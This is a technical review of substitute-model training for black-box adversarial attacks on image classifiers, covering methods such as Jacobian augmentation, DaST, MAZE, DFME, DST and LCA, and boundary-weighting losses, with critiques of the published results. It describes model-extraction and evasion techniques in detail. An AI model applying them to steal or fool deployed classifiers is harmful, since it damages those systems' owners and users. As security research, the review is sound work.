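# Output matching and decision-boundary constraints in substitute training for black-box adversarial attacks

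## Substitute attacks and what the copy has to get right

An adversarial attack makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer by changing its input very slightly. In a substitute attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the classifier, called the target model (T), and read its answers. They train a second classifier, the substitute model (S), on those answers and use it to work out the harmful changes. Some papers call S a surrogate. Researchers run these attacks to measure how exposed a model remains when its owner keeps its weights secret. Most of the experiments use small image benchmarks, chiefly MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

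### Outputs, perturbations and access

For an input x, a classifier computes a vector of class probabilities and labels x with the most probable class. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and the label changes across it.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) start with a clean image that the model classifies correctly. They define an adversarial example as an altered version that looks the same to a person but that the model misclassifies. Random noise causes such errors far less often, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

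Researchers make "looks the same" measurable by setting a perturbation bound, usually a number ε that is the most any single pixel may change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason why a small ε can be enough. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

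With white-box access, attackers know T's architecture and parameters and can compute how each pixel affects its output. With black-box access, they can only observe what T returns (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). T returns a probability for every class under probability access, but only the top class under label-only access. Label-only access hides the margin, because T gives the same answer for an image it assigns to "cat" with probability 0.51 as for one it assigns with probability 0.99.

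Substitute attacks are possible because adversarial examples transfer: an example computed on one model often fools another. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this by 2014 for networks with different architectures and different training data. Transfer is partial and can be asymmetrical. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist adversarial examples. The resistant network erred on 19.6% of the examples computed on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network erred on 40.9% of those computed on the resistant one.

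### The attack algorithms

Three algorithms for computing adversarial examples recur in nearly all the results.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the model's loss L with respect to the input and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the correct class. Because FGSM computes only one gradient, it is fast but comparatively weak.

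The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and clips the image after each step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that for moderate ε it fooled an ImageNet classifier more often than FGSM did, and with finer changes to the image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one, but the version Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from a random point in that region. They restarted it 100,000 times on single images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

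Some experiments also use the C&W attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. All of these attacks need the gradients of the model they run on. An attacker with only black-box access to T cannot compute its gradients, so the attacker uses those of S instead.

Each algorithm has an untargeted form, which aims for any wrong class, and a targeted form, which aims for one class chosen in advance. In FGSM, BIM and PGD, an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class.

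### The common procedure, and how researchers count success

Nearly every substitute attack follows the same four steps.

1. Obtain inputs. These may be a few real images or synthetic ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, note that privacy and transmission limits often put T's own training data out of reach, and in the data-free setting a generator network has to supply all the inputs.
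2. Query T with them and record its answers. The number of inputs that the attacker may submit is the query budget.
3. Train S on the pairs of inputs and answers.
4. Compute adversarial examples on S, then submit them to T and see how many fool it.

The methods differ in how they choose inputs at the first step and in what they train S to do at the third. Output matching trains S to minimise a distance between its output vector and T's on the same inputs. A boundary constraint is any loss term, sample weight or choice of training data meant to make S's class regions coincide with T's.

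The attack success rate comes from the fourth step. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a data-free method, uses a common definition of the rate as n/m, where m is the number of adversarial examples and n is the number that fool T. For untargeted attacks, it uses only images that T classifies correctly, because an image that T already gets wrong would count as a success without any attack. For targeted attacks, it leaves out images that T already places in the chosen class.

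A success rate is also hard to interpret without its perturbation bound. In one MNIST experiment with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial examples from the same kind of substitute fooled T 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% of the time at ε = 0.5. Two papers that use different bounds can therefore report very different rates for substitutes of equal quality.

### The first label-only attack

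That experiment comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which most later substitute training builds on. The attacker in that paper sees only the labels T outputs, does not know T's architecture and has no large training set. Earlier attacks had relied on inside knowledge of the model or on an independently collected set of labelled data.

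For their main test, they uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, a company whose online service trained classifiers automatically, and received a model with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not inspect. They then needed inputs to train S. Substitutes trained on T's labels for random noise images failed to learn, so the researchers started with a small set of real digits and extended it with a procedure they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

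The Jacobian of S is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel. It shows in which directions S's output varies most around a given image. In each round the researchers had T label the current set, trained S from scratch on those labels, and then added one new image for every image x already in the set:

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_S(x)[T(x)])

Here T(x) is the label that T gave to x, J_S(x)[T(x)] is the row of the Jacobian for that label, and λ is a step size, which they set to 0.1. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. They wanted to query T where its output seemed likely to vary.

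Papernot and colleagues designed this to produce a substitute "capable of mimicking the oracle decision boundaries" with few queries, where "oracle" is their word for T. They said explicitly that the aim was not to make S accurate. In this report's terms, the method is a boundary constraint applied through the choice of training data.

It is less clear whether the procedure leads towards the boundary. With a positive λ, the step raises S's output for the class that T has just assigned, so to a first approximation it moves the image deeper into that class. The researchers later found that flipping the sign of λ at intervals improved the copy. After nine rounds, the fidelity of S, meaning the share of test images on which it agreed with T's labels, was 89.28%, up from 78.01%. They suggested that flipping the sign helps because repeated steps in one direction push images outside the valid range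 of pixel values. Another possible reason is that the reversed steps are the ones that move images towards the boundary.

The substitute for MetaMind's model started from 150 MNIST test images and reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples computed on the substitute at ε = 0.3. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00% accuracy, and MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the examples computed on it.

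These rates cover all 10,000 MNIST test images, including those the model misclassified before any perturbation. Zhou and colleagues later excluded such images from their own rates, but doing so here would have only a small effect. If the model's test accuracy was what MetaMind reported, the 84.24% rate would change to between 83.4% and 88.7%.

The same method worked against models that the team had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. With 800 queries and a logistic regression as S, the misclassification rates were 96.19% for the Amazon model and 88.94% for the Google model. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers used only the labels.

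### Does an accurate copy attack better?

If the boundary is what matters, S could be a mediocre classifier and still produce good attacks. Papernot and colleagues compared three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier and concluded that there was "no strong correlation" between a substitute's accuracy and the transfer of its examples. Examples from the substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from the two with 71.42%.

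Their own MNIST data complicate the claim. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures against one locally trained T, and the substitutes' accuracy and transfer had a correlation coefficient of about 0.88. Much of this correlation comes from architecture. The best substitute shared T's design (82.81% accuracy, 75.74% transfer), and the three without convolutional layers, which detect local image patterns, did worst at 43% to 54% transfer. Among the other five, accuracy ranges from 74.67% to 79.19% and transfer from 61.17% to 65.95%, with no visible trend between them. Accuracy may therefore predict transfer because it reflects how well a substitute's design suits the task.

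In a later experiment, *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also found a positive relation between substitute accuracy and attack success. As the query budget grew from 10,000 to 200,000, a CIFAR-10 substitute's accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8%, and its untargeted BIM success rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. More queries can improve every aspect of a substitute at once, including its decision boundaries, so this does not show that higher accuracy caused the higher success rate. Still, attack success rose by about 30 percentage points while accuracy rose by less than four.

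Papernot and colleagues also examined gradients to explain transfer. FGSM uses only the signs of a model's gradient, so it would produce the same perturbation for S and T if their signs matched at every pixel. A chi-square test on the signs gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for the nine substitutes, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign matrices, which rules out independence between the substitutes' signs and the target's. However, the scores do not rank the substitutes by how well they transferred, since the one that transferred best had the lowest score.

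Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against making S resemble T in every respect. Defensive distillation trains a classifier in a way that flattens its gradients near the training images. Distilled MNIST models resisted FGSM applied directly, but FGSM examples made on a substitute trained on their labels succeeded against them at every distillation setting tried. The substitute had reproduced the labels without the flat gradients. A numerically perfect copy would also have had flat gradients, and FGSM should have failed on it as it did on T. The result is limited to a weak attack, and Carlini and Wagner soon defeated defensive distillation with a stronger one under white-box access.

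### Numbers or boundaries

In this literature, the aim of copying boundaries came before the aim of matching probabilities. Papernot and colleagues stated it in 2016 for attackers who saw no probabilities. Work from the same year on extracting models through prediction services aimed instead to recover exact parameter values. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues trained S on generated images to minimise the distance between its probability vector and T's. They reasoned that if the two models agreed on every input, attacks computed on S would succeed as often as white-box attacks on T. Later work added explicit loss terms for the boundary, partly to correct output matching. In *Inter-Class Topology Alignment for Efficient Black-Box Substitute Attacks*, Meng, Shao and colleagues (2024) object that existing schemes train S to mimic T's outputs without fully simulating T's decision space, so T puts the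 resulting examples in classes the attacker did not choose.

No real substitute agrees with T everywhere, and which errors matter depends on whether the aim is to match T's probabilities or its decision boundary. Suppose that T gives an image the probabilities 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog". A substitute that returns 0.49 and 0.51 nearly matches T's probabilities but puts the image on the wrong side of the boundary. One that returns 0.95 and 0.05 gives the same label as T, although its probabilities are far off. With a limited query budget and a network of limited size, should S copy T's probabilities or its decision boundary?

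## Training the substitute to reproduce the target's outputs

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, write the output-matching objective as

min over S of E_{x∼X} [ d(S(x), T(x)) ]

where d is a measure of distance between two output vectors, X is the set of inputs and E is the average over them. Ideally X would be T's own training data. In the data-free setting the attacker has to put something else in its place, and output-matching methods differ more in that choice than in their choice of d.

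### Choosing the distance

Let Sᵢ and Tᵢ be the probabilities that the two models give to class i. Most papers use one of three distances:

- L2 distance, √Σᵢ(Sᵢ − Tᵢ)², which treats a gap of 0.01 the same way whether T's probability is 0.5 or 0.02.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ Tᵢ log(Tᵢ/Sᵢ), which works with ratios and so penalises S heavily for giving almost nothing to a class that has some probability under T.
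- Cross-entropy, −log S_c, where c is the class that T returned. This is the usual choice under label-only access, because it needs nothing from T except the label.

The case for using probabilities comes from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small network on the outputs of a larger one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean argued in 2015 that the probabilities of the less likely classes show how the large network relates those classes to the input, which a label alone does not show. Suppose T gives a handwritten digit probabilities of 0.7 for "7", 0.2 for "1" and 0.1 for "9", while S swaps the last two probabilities. The L2 distance between the outputs is 0.14 and the KL divergence is 0.07, so training on either one would correct the mistake. Cross-entropy on the label "7" is 0.36, the same as for a perfect copy of T, and it would drop to 0.02 if S gave "7" a probability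 of 0.98. Label-only training therefore pushes S to be more confident than T, and on any single input it carries no information about the order of the less likely classes.

The choice of distance can change attack results considerably. *DST* (Wang, Qian et al., 2022) trained one substitute with mean squared error (the L2 distance, squared and averaged) and another with KL divergence. Against an MNIST classifier, untargeted PGD examples succeeded 30.82% of the time with squared error and 48.99% with KL. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the rates were 12.40% and 21.36%. One likely reason is that squared error gives very small gradients when S is confidently wrong, so S corrects its worst mistakes slowly.

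### The game between generator and substitute

In DaST, Zhou and colleagues replace X with the images that a generator network G produces from random noise z. The two networks have opposite objectives:

max over G, min over S of d(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))

In each round, G produces a batch of images and T labels them. The attacker then updates S to reduce the distance d between the outputs of S and T, and updates G to increase it. This should keep G producing images that S still gets wrong, so that the attacker doesn't waste queries on images S has already learned. For stability, Zhou and colleagues give G the loss e^(−d), which equals 1 when S matches T and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

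Without a constraint, G may produce images from only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore built G with a separate branch for each class and added a label-control loss, which is low when an image from branch n belongs to class n. Ideally, T would classify the images for this loss, but training G on T's classifications requires T's gradients. They used S's classifications instead, on the grounds that S comes to resemble T as training proceeds. The control is therefore weakest early in training, when S does not yet resemble T.

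The disagreement term has a similar problem. Changing a pixel changes both S(x) and T(x), but the attacker can compute only the change in S(x). Zhou and colleagues don't describe a way to estimate the change in T(x).

DaST still produced usable substitutes. On MNIST, when the target returned probabilities, untargeted BIM examples made with the DaST substitute succeeded against the target 96.36% of the time, compared with 85.70% for a network trained on the same 60,000 images as the target. When the target returned only labels, DaST's rate fell to 64.61%. On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained on probabilities classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, but its BIM examples succeeded 59.71% of the time, close to the 59.18% for a network trained on real data.

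Training on probabilities did not always help. Zhou and colleagues also attacked the example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which they deployed as a web service. BIM attacks succeeded 98.35% of the time with the label-only substitute and 96.42% with the probability-trained one. The label-only substitute was also more accurate (90.75% against 79.35%). The researchers suggest that the probability-trained substitute overfitted because the Azure model was so simple. The label-only substitute needed about 20 million queries to converge, ten times as many as the probability-trained one.

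### Estimating a gradient that T does not reveal

Two further methods from 2020 estimate the missing part of the gradient by querying T. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, start from the chain rule, which splits the gradient of the generator's loss L into two factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

Here θ stands for the generator's parameters and x for the image it produces. The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly. The first depends on T, so MAZE approximates it by moving x a small distance δ in a random direction u, querying T again and observing how much L changes:

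g(u) = n · [L(x + δu) − L(x)] / δ · u

where n is the number of values in the image. A single direction gives a noisy estimate, so MAZE averages over m directions. Working at the level of the image makes this affordable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, whereas a generator can have millions of parameters.

The method still uses many queries. Each image x in a generator update requires m + 1 queries, one for x itself and one for each of the m directions. With Kariyappa and colleagues' settings (m = 10, batches of 128, one generator update and five substitute updates per round), a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Of these, 1,408 (about 69%) are used to update the generator, which produces the images to query. Their default query budget was 30 million.

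MAZE's gradient estimates seem to be good enough. In a control experiment, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator the target's true gradients. This improved the substitute's accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, but the difference was negligible at 30 million queries. With estimated gradients, the substitute reached 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 92.26%.

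However, that figure measures accuracy, and Kariyappa and colleagues were studying model theft. When Wang and colleagues later used MAZE for untargeted attacks on nine targets, it beat DaST on five and lost on four, so better gradients for the generator did not consistently produce better adversarial examples.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, use nearly the same game and the same way of estimating gradients. Their method, DFME, differs mainly in its distance. It compares logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step, and adds up the absolute differences:

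d = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

where vᵢ and sᵢ are the logits of T and S. An attacker who sees only T's probabilities can recover its logits approximately, because the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that all the classes share.

Truong and colleagues chose the absolute difference because they hypothesized that KL divergence weakens the generator's training signal as S improves. The generator learns from the slope of the loss. When the outputs of S and T are close, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its slope shrinks with the remaining gap. The absolute difference keeps the same slope in each logit until the gap closes. They report that their loss gave more accurate copies than KL divergence did. DFME reached 0.92 times T's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries.

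Neither estimate works well under label-only access. A tiny step in a random direction almost never changes T's label, so T's contribution to the measured difference is nearly always zero. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes a later method, DFMS-HL, which works with labels alone because it does not estimate gradients. Its generator learns to imitate a synthetic dataset of random shapes on coloured backgrounds while keeping S's predicted classes balanced. The paper points out that using this dataset "breaks the truly data-free setting".

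### Matching the distances between outputs

DaST, MAZE and DFME compare S and T on one image at a time. Wang and colleagues' method, DST, also compares how the outputs within a batch relate to one another. It treats the batch as a graph in which each output vector is a node, and the edge between two nodes is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. S and T each produce such a graph from the same images, and the loss adds the differences between the two graphs:

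L = α₁ Σⱼ KL(Tʲ, Sʲ) + α₂ MSE(Aᵀ, Aˢ)

Tʲ and Sʲ are the two models' outputs for image j, and Aᵀ and Aˢ are the tables of edge lengths. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1 and used batches of 500 images, which gives 124,750 distinct pairs. They train S to reduce this loss and the generator to raise it.

The edges contain no information about T beyond what is in the nodes, because if every output matched exactly, every distance would match too. The edge term can therefore only matter while the match is imperfect, by changing which errors S corrects first. The node term is still necessary because S could reproduce all the distances and still have two classes swapped. Wang and colleagues say that the graph helps S learn a decision boundary closer to T's, but no part of the loss refers to the boundary, so DST remains a form of output matching.

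DST's second component is a small gate in each block of S that controls whether the block is used or skipped, so the depth of S adapts to the target. The full method's gains over DaST depend on both components, so their effects need to be separated. The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates (%) for untargeted PGD attacks with probability access and a ResNet-34 as the basic substitute.

| Target model | DaST | DST, graph matching only | Full DST |
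|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 63.34 | 59.32 | 70.48 |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 60.38 | 64.40 | 72.49 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 56.21 | 56.28 | 63.72 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 43.64 | 39.21 | 47.20 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 56.25 | 50.90 | 58.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.36 | 46.29 | 54.93 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 32.94 | 23.55 | 34.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 27.32 | 24.81 | 31.39 |

The full DST method beats DaST on all eight targets, by 1 to 12 percentage points, but with graph matching alone it falls below DaST on six of them. Graph matching still improves on DST's own baseline, raising the attack success rate from 48.99% to 59.32% against the MNIST AlexNet and from 21.36% to 24.81% against the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. It also seems to reduce the number of queries needed. Against the Azure example model, the KL baseline reached 70.28% after 30 million queries, while the same baseline with graph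 matching reached 83.24% after 13 million.

The smaller gains are hard to interpret. Against the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, DST leads DaST by 58.21% to 56.25%. In Zhou and colleagues' PGD tests against a VGG-16 on the same dataset, DaST scored 10.04%, 29.10% or 56.14% depending on which of three architectures they used for S. The two-point lead is much smaller than that variation. Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs for each result but did not report how much the runs differed.

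### Keeping the loss and changing the images

Output matching constrains the substitute S only on the inputs that the attacker sends, so the choice of inputs can greatly affect the substitute's accuracy. Truong and colleagues used images from other datasets to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 95.5%. The copy reached 93.5% with images from CIFAR-100, which come from the same original collection as CIFAR-10, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with MNIST digits.

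Shao and colleagues therefore keep the loss conventional in their method, Latent Code Augmentation (LCA), and focus on the images. The loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and mean squared error between the two models' outputs, and under label-only access only the cross-entropy remains. The images come from Stable Diffusion, a publicly available, pretrained text-to-image model, so the attacker does not have to train a new generator for each target.

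Prompting Stable Diffusion with class names alone worked poorly. The results included drawings, close-ups and pictures of text, and for some classes T classified fewer than 10% of the images as the intended class. LCA deals with this in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker generates images from class names and queries T with each image and a copy with a little random noise added. LCA keeps an image if T's output barely changes or, when T returns only labels, if the label stays the same. The reasoning comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. Training tends to leave the training examples far from the model's decision boundary, where noise has little effect. The selected images share this property with T's training data, although none of them were in it. The attacker stores them as latent codes, the compressed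 form in which Stable Diffusion represents images.

In the second stage, LCA alters the stored codes by shifting, rotating, cropping or blending them, and Stable Diffusion turns the results into new images. The attacker queries T with these images and trains S on T's outputs. With ten stored codes per class, the first stage took 389 queries on CIFAR-10, out of a budget of 500,000.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100, a substitute trained on images from class-name prompts had an untargeted success rate of 60.85% against a ResNet-50, using BIM and probability access. Training on the selected images raised the rate to 65.51%, and adding the altered codes raised it to 97.59%. Most of the gain therefore came from varying a small set of suitable images rather than from selecting them. The full method reached 97.98% with labels only, so the probabilities of the other classes made no visible difference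 to untargeted attacks on this target.

Shao and colleagues also report large leads for LCA over DaST, DST and a version of MAZE that uses some real data. The comparisons with DST and MAZE need caution because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. For BIM on CIFAR-10, one table gives 78.54% for DST and 90.97% for MAZE, and the other gives the same figures the other way round. LCA's rate, 93.33%, is higher than both.

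They count LCA as data-free because Stable Diffusion was not trained or fine-tuned on T's training data. LCA still relies on what Stable Diffusion learned from a very large collection of web images, and the attacker has to know the names of T's classes. DST assumes less, since Wang and colleagues designed it for attackers who don't even know how many classes T has.

### Oscillation, collapse and knowing when to stop

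LCA uses a fixed image generator, so it also avoids the min-max game, which is difficult to train. Zhang and colleagues plotted the losses, accuracy and attack success of DaST and DFME during training and found that each method failed in a different way.

In DaST, the losses of both networks fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. The substitute's accuracy stayed around 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes, and its attack success fluctuated widely as it declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate measure of disagreement that DaST uses to train its generator. DFME, which estimates T's gradient, was more stable, but its accuracy and attack success remained low. The substitute's loss stayed close to zero while the generator's loss rose. The generator was producing similar images on which S's outputs already matched T's, so training on them could not improve S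 further. Zhang and colleagues call this model collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that collapse is inevitable even with unlimited queries, which goes further than their evidence. In their own CIFAR-10 experiment, DFME eventually reached an attack success rate of 97.8%. Their text gives the budget as 400 million queries, although the plot ends at 4 million. DFME's accuracy at that point was 43.9%, far below what Truong and colleagues had reported with 20 million queries. It is more defensible to conclude that the competition between the generator and S wastes many queries before it settles, and may fail altogether on a small budget. Zhang and colleagues ended the competition and instead trained the generator to produce varied images that S classifies confidently and that are spread evenly across the classes.

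When the game is unstable, a data-free attacker also cannot tell when to stop training. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) tested what they considered the best existing method on CIFAR-10. It trains several substitutes together and uses only T's labels. An attacker who stopped after 7.4 million queries would have had a substitute with 51.43% accuracy, compared with 74.10% after 8.8 million. Choosing the better stopping point requires real test images, which a data-free attacker does not have. The published procedure for DaST has the same problem, because its stopping rule depends on the substitute's accuracy and attack success.

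Nguyen and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the alternation between updating the two networks. Each generator update changes the kind of images it produces, so S trains on new data and forgets some of what it learned from the old. Truong and colleagues had already described their generator as one that "chases a moving target". Kariyappa and colleagues had addressed this forgetting by retraining S on stored images and answers from earlier rounds, which requires no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

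Nguyen and colleagues' method, MetaDFME, keeps this kind of replay and also slows the generator down. It maintains a base generator with parameters θ. In each round a temporary copy takes a few training steps towards images on which several substitutes disagree, ending with parameters θ′, and this copy produces the images for the round. The base then moves only part of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + η(θ′ − θ)

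with η setting the size of the move. Because every round starts from a slowly changing base, the images from different rounds have more in common. The generator's loss depends only on the substitutes, so the method does not need to estimate T's gradient and works with labels alone.

Nguyen and colleagues report much steadier accuracy and improvements of up to 10.3% over the earlier method. They did not aim to measure attack success, and steadier accuracy does not guarantee it. In Zhang and colleagues' long run of DFME, a substitute that misclassified more than half of its test images still produced adversarial examples that nearly always worked.

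The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that generators are still central to data-free copying, but that newer methods select images more carefully. It describes one such method, DFHL-RS, which uses only the target's output labels. The method generates images near the decision boundary and reuses them to reduce the number of queries.

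## Three ways of constraining the decision boundary

Plain output matching averages the distance between the outputs of S and T over all inputs, so an error deep inside a class counts as much as an equally large error beside the decision boundary. Only the error beside the boundary can change the label that S gives. Researchers have tried to correct for this by counting some images more than once, by choosing images near the boundary, and by training S on adversarial examples. One formula covers most of their methods:

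min over S of E_{x∼X} [ w(x) · d(S(x), T(x)) ]

Here w(x) is the weight of image x, which is 1 for every image in plain output matching. The methods below change w or the set of images X, and mostly keep the distance d the same.

### Counting some images more than once

Zhang and colleagues, who dropped the contest between generator and substitute, train S on their generated images with a loss in three parts:

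L_S = L_dis + β₁ L_bd + β₂ L_adv

- L_dis = d(T(x), S(x))
- L_bd = d(T(x), S(x)) · 1{argmax T(x) ≠ argmax S(x)}
- L_adv = d(T(x), S(x)) · 1{argmax T(x̂) = argmax S(x̂)}

"Argmax" selects the top class, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The image x̂ is an adversarial example that PGD computes on S, starting from x. The distance d is the L2 norm under probability access and cross-entropy under label-only access.

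L_dis is ordinary output matching. The other two terms repeat the same distance for some of the images. Both β₁ and β₂ are 1 by default, so each image has a weight of 1, 2 or 3:

| Labels from S and T on x | Labels from S and T on x̂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 1 |
| Same | Same | 2 |
| Different | Different | 2 |
| Different | Same | 3 |

A tiny change in S's parameters almost never changes whether either condition holds, so the conditions contribute no gradient of their own and only multiply the gradient from output matching.

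Zhang and colleagues call L_bd the boundary support loss. They reason that images on which S and T disagree lie mainly between the two models' boundaries, so giving these images extra weight should bring the boundaries together. L_bd requires no additional queries, because the attacker already has T's output for x.

L_adv, the adversarial samples support loss, gives more weight to images whose adversarial examples transfer easily. Zhang and colleagues take easy transfer as a sign that the decision boundaries of S and T are close near x, and they want S to keep moving "in the right direction" there. To check whether x̂ transfers, the attacker has to send it to T as well as x. If every image needs this check, a fixed query budget covers half as many images.

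An obvious objection to L_adv is that it adds weight where transfer already works. An adversarial example that fools S but not T reveals the kind of error that makes an attack fail, yet L_adv adds nothing for that image. One possible reply is that the extra weight protects a local match with T that later updates to S might otherwise undo.

The condition can also be met when the adversarial example doesn't transfer, because it only compares the two models' labels on x̂. If PGD fails to fool S, both models may keep their original label, and the image still gets the extra weight. Or suppose that T labels x "cat" and S labels it "dog". If PGD changes S's label to "cat" while T's label stays the same, the two models agree on x̂ and the image gets the maximum weight of 3.

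Even a genuine transfer does not show that the boundaries are close. For example, S's boundary might lie 3 units along the straight line from x to x̂, with x̂ at 4 units. If T also changes its label along this line, its boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 4 units, so it could be at 2.9 or at 1.

L_adv also wastes some of the information from its extra query. T's output for x̂ only switches the weight on or off, and the loss never compares the two models' outputs at x̂. Removing L_adv still lowered attack success by a few percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the term may help for a reason other than the one they give.

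### What a double weight can do

Whether L_bd shifts much emphasis to the boundary depends on the distance. Take two images under probability access, with "cat" as the first class and "dog" as the second:

| | T's output | S's output | Same label? | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.028 |
| Image B | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | Yes | 0.269 |

S mislabels only image A. L_bd doubles image A's contribution to 0.057, still about a fifth of image B's. If L_adv applied to image A but not to image B, image A's contribution would rise to 0.085, or just under a third of image B's. Image A would need a weight of about 9.5 to count as much as image B.

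These figures are shares of the loss, but training follows the gradient of the loss. If the attacker computes the plain L2 distance for each image separately, the gradient with respect to S's output has the same length however small the gap is. Measured at the logits, image A's gradient is then about one and a half times as large as image B's before any extra weight, and three times as large with it. If the attacker squares the distance, the gradient shrinks along with the gap, and even with a double weight image A's gradient is only a third as large as image B's. Zhang and colleagues specify an "L2 Norm" without saying whether they square it, and the strength of L_bd depends on that choice.

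Under label-only access, T returns "cat" for both images, and the cross-entropy is 0.71 for image A and 0.22 for image B. Image A, which S mislabels, already counts for about three times as much as image B, and L_bd raises this to more than six times. Mislabelled images tend to count for more because when S prefers a different class from T's, it gives T's class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. L_bd therefore strengthens an emphasis that the loss already has. When T returns probabilities and the loss is a squared distance, L_bd works against the loss's emphasis and is probably too weak to reverse it.

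L_bd also can only reweight disagreements on images that the attacker generates. Zhang and colleagues reward their generator for images that S assigns to a chosen class, which tends to move the images away from S's boundary. They reduce this effect by randomly smoothing the target probabilities, so that the generator isn't trained to make S completely confident.

### Choosing images near the boundary

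The generator in Zhou and colleagues' DaST learns to increase the distance between the outputs of S and T, which favours images like B over images like A. In *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (2022), Sun, Cheng and colleagues try to generate images like A instead. They argue that images far from the boundary cannot teach S how T decides, especially when T returns only labels.

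Their main tool is a loss for the generator that they call inter-class similarity:

L_sim = | (1/N) Σₓ ( max_{i≠k} sᵢ(x) − s_k(x) ) |

Here sᵢ(x) is S's logit for class i, k is the class that the generator was meant to produce, and N is the number of images in the batch. The term inside the sum is the difference between the logit for class k and the largest logit among the other classes. It is zero when the two logits are equal, which means the image lies on S's decision boundary. Sun and colleagues took this difference from the C&W attack, which uses it to push an image from one class into another.

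A second loss, L_cla, is the cross-entropy between S's output and the intended class, and it encourages the generator to produce images that S places in that class. The two losses conflict for any image that S classifies as intended. L_sim has the stronger effect because a one-unit rise in the intended class's logit lowers the cross-entropy by less than one, and because Sun and colleagues give L_sim a weight of 2 and L_cla a weight of 1.2. With only these two losses, the generator would do best by bringing the top two classes close to a tie.

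As printed in the paper, L_sim takes the absolute value of the average over the batch, so images well inside their class can cancel out images well outside it, and the average can be zero with no image near the boundary. L_cla makes this less likely because it penalises images outside their class.

The images near the boundary also need to be spread along it. If every generated "cat" were nearly a "dog", S would learn little about where T separates cats from trucks. Sun and colleagues therefore add L_div, a loss based on the probabilities that S gives to the unintended classes. It is lowest when, across the images of a class, S gives each of the other classes the same probability overall.

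The last part of the method keeps the images somewhat realistic. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generated images from a few thousand real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Sun and colleagues argue that without this restriction, the generator wastes its training searching the whole space of possible images. The real images don't have to resemble T's training data. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 4,000 photographs of birds or of places.

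Papernot and colleagues grew their training set from real digits for a similar reason. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, randomly sampled points would mostly fall outside the region that T's training data occupies. Such points could still lie on one of T's boundaries, but on a part that no attack on a real image would cross.

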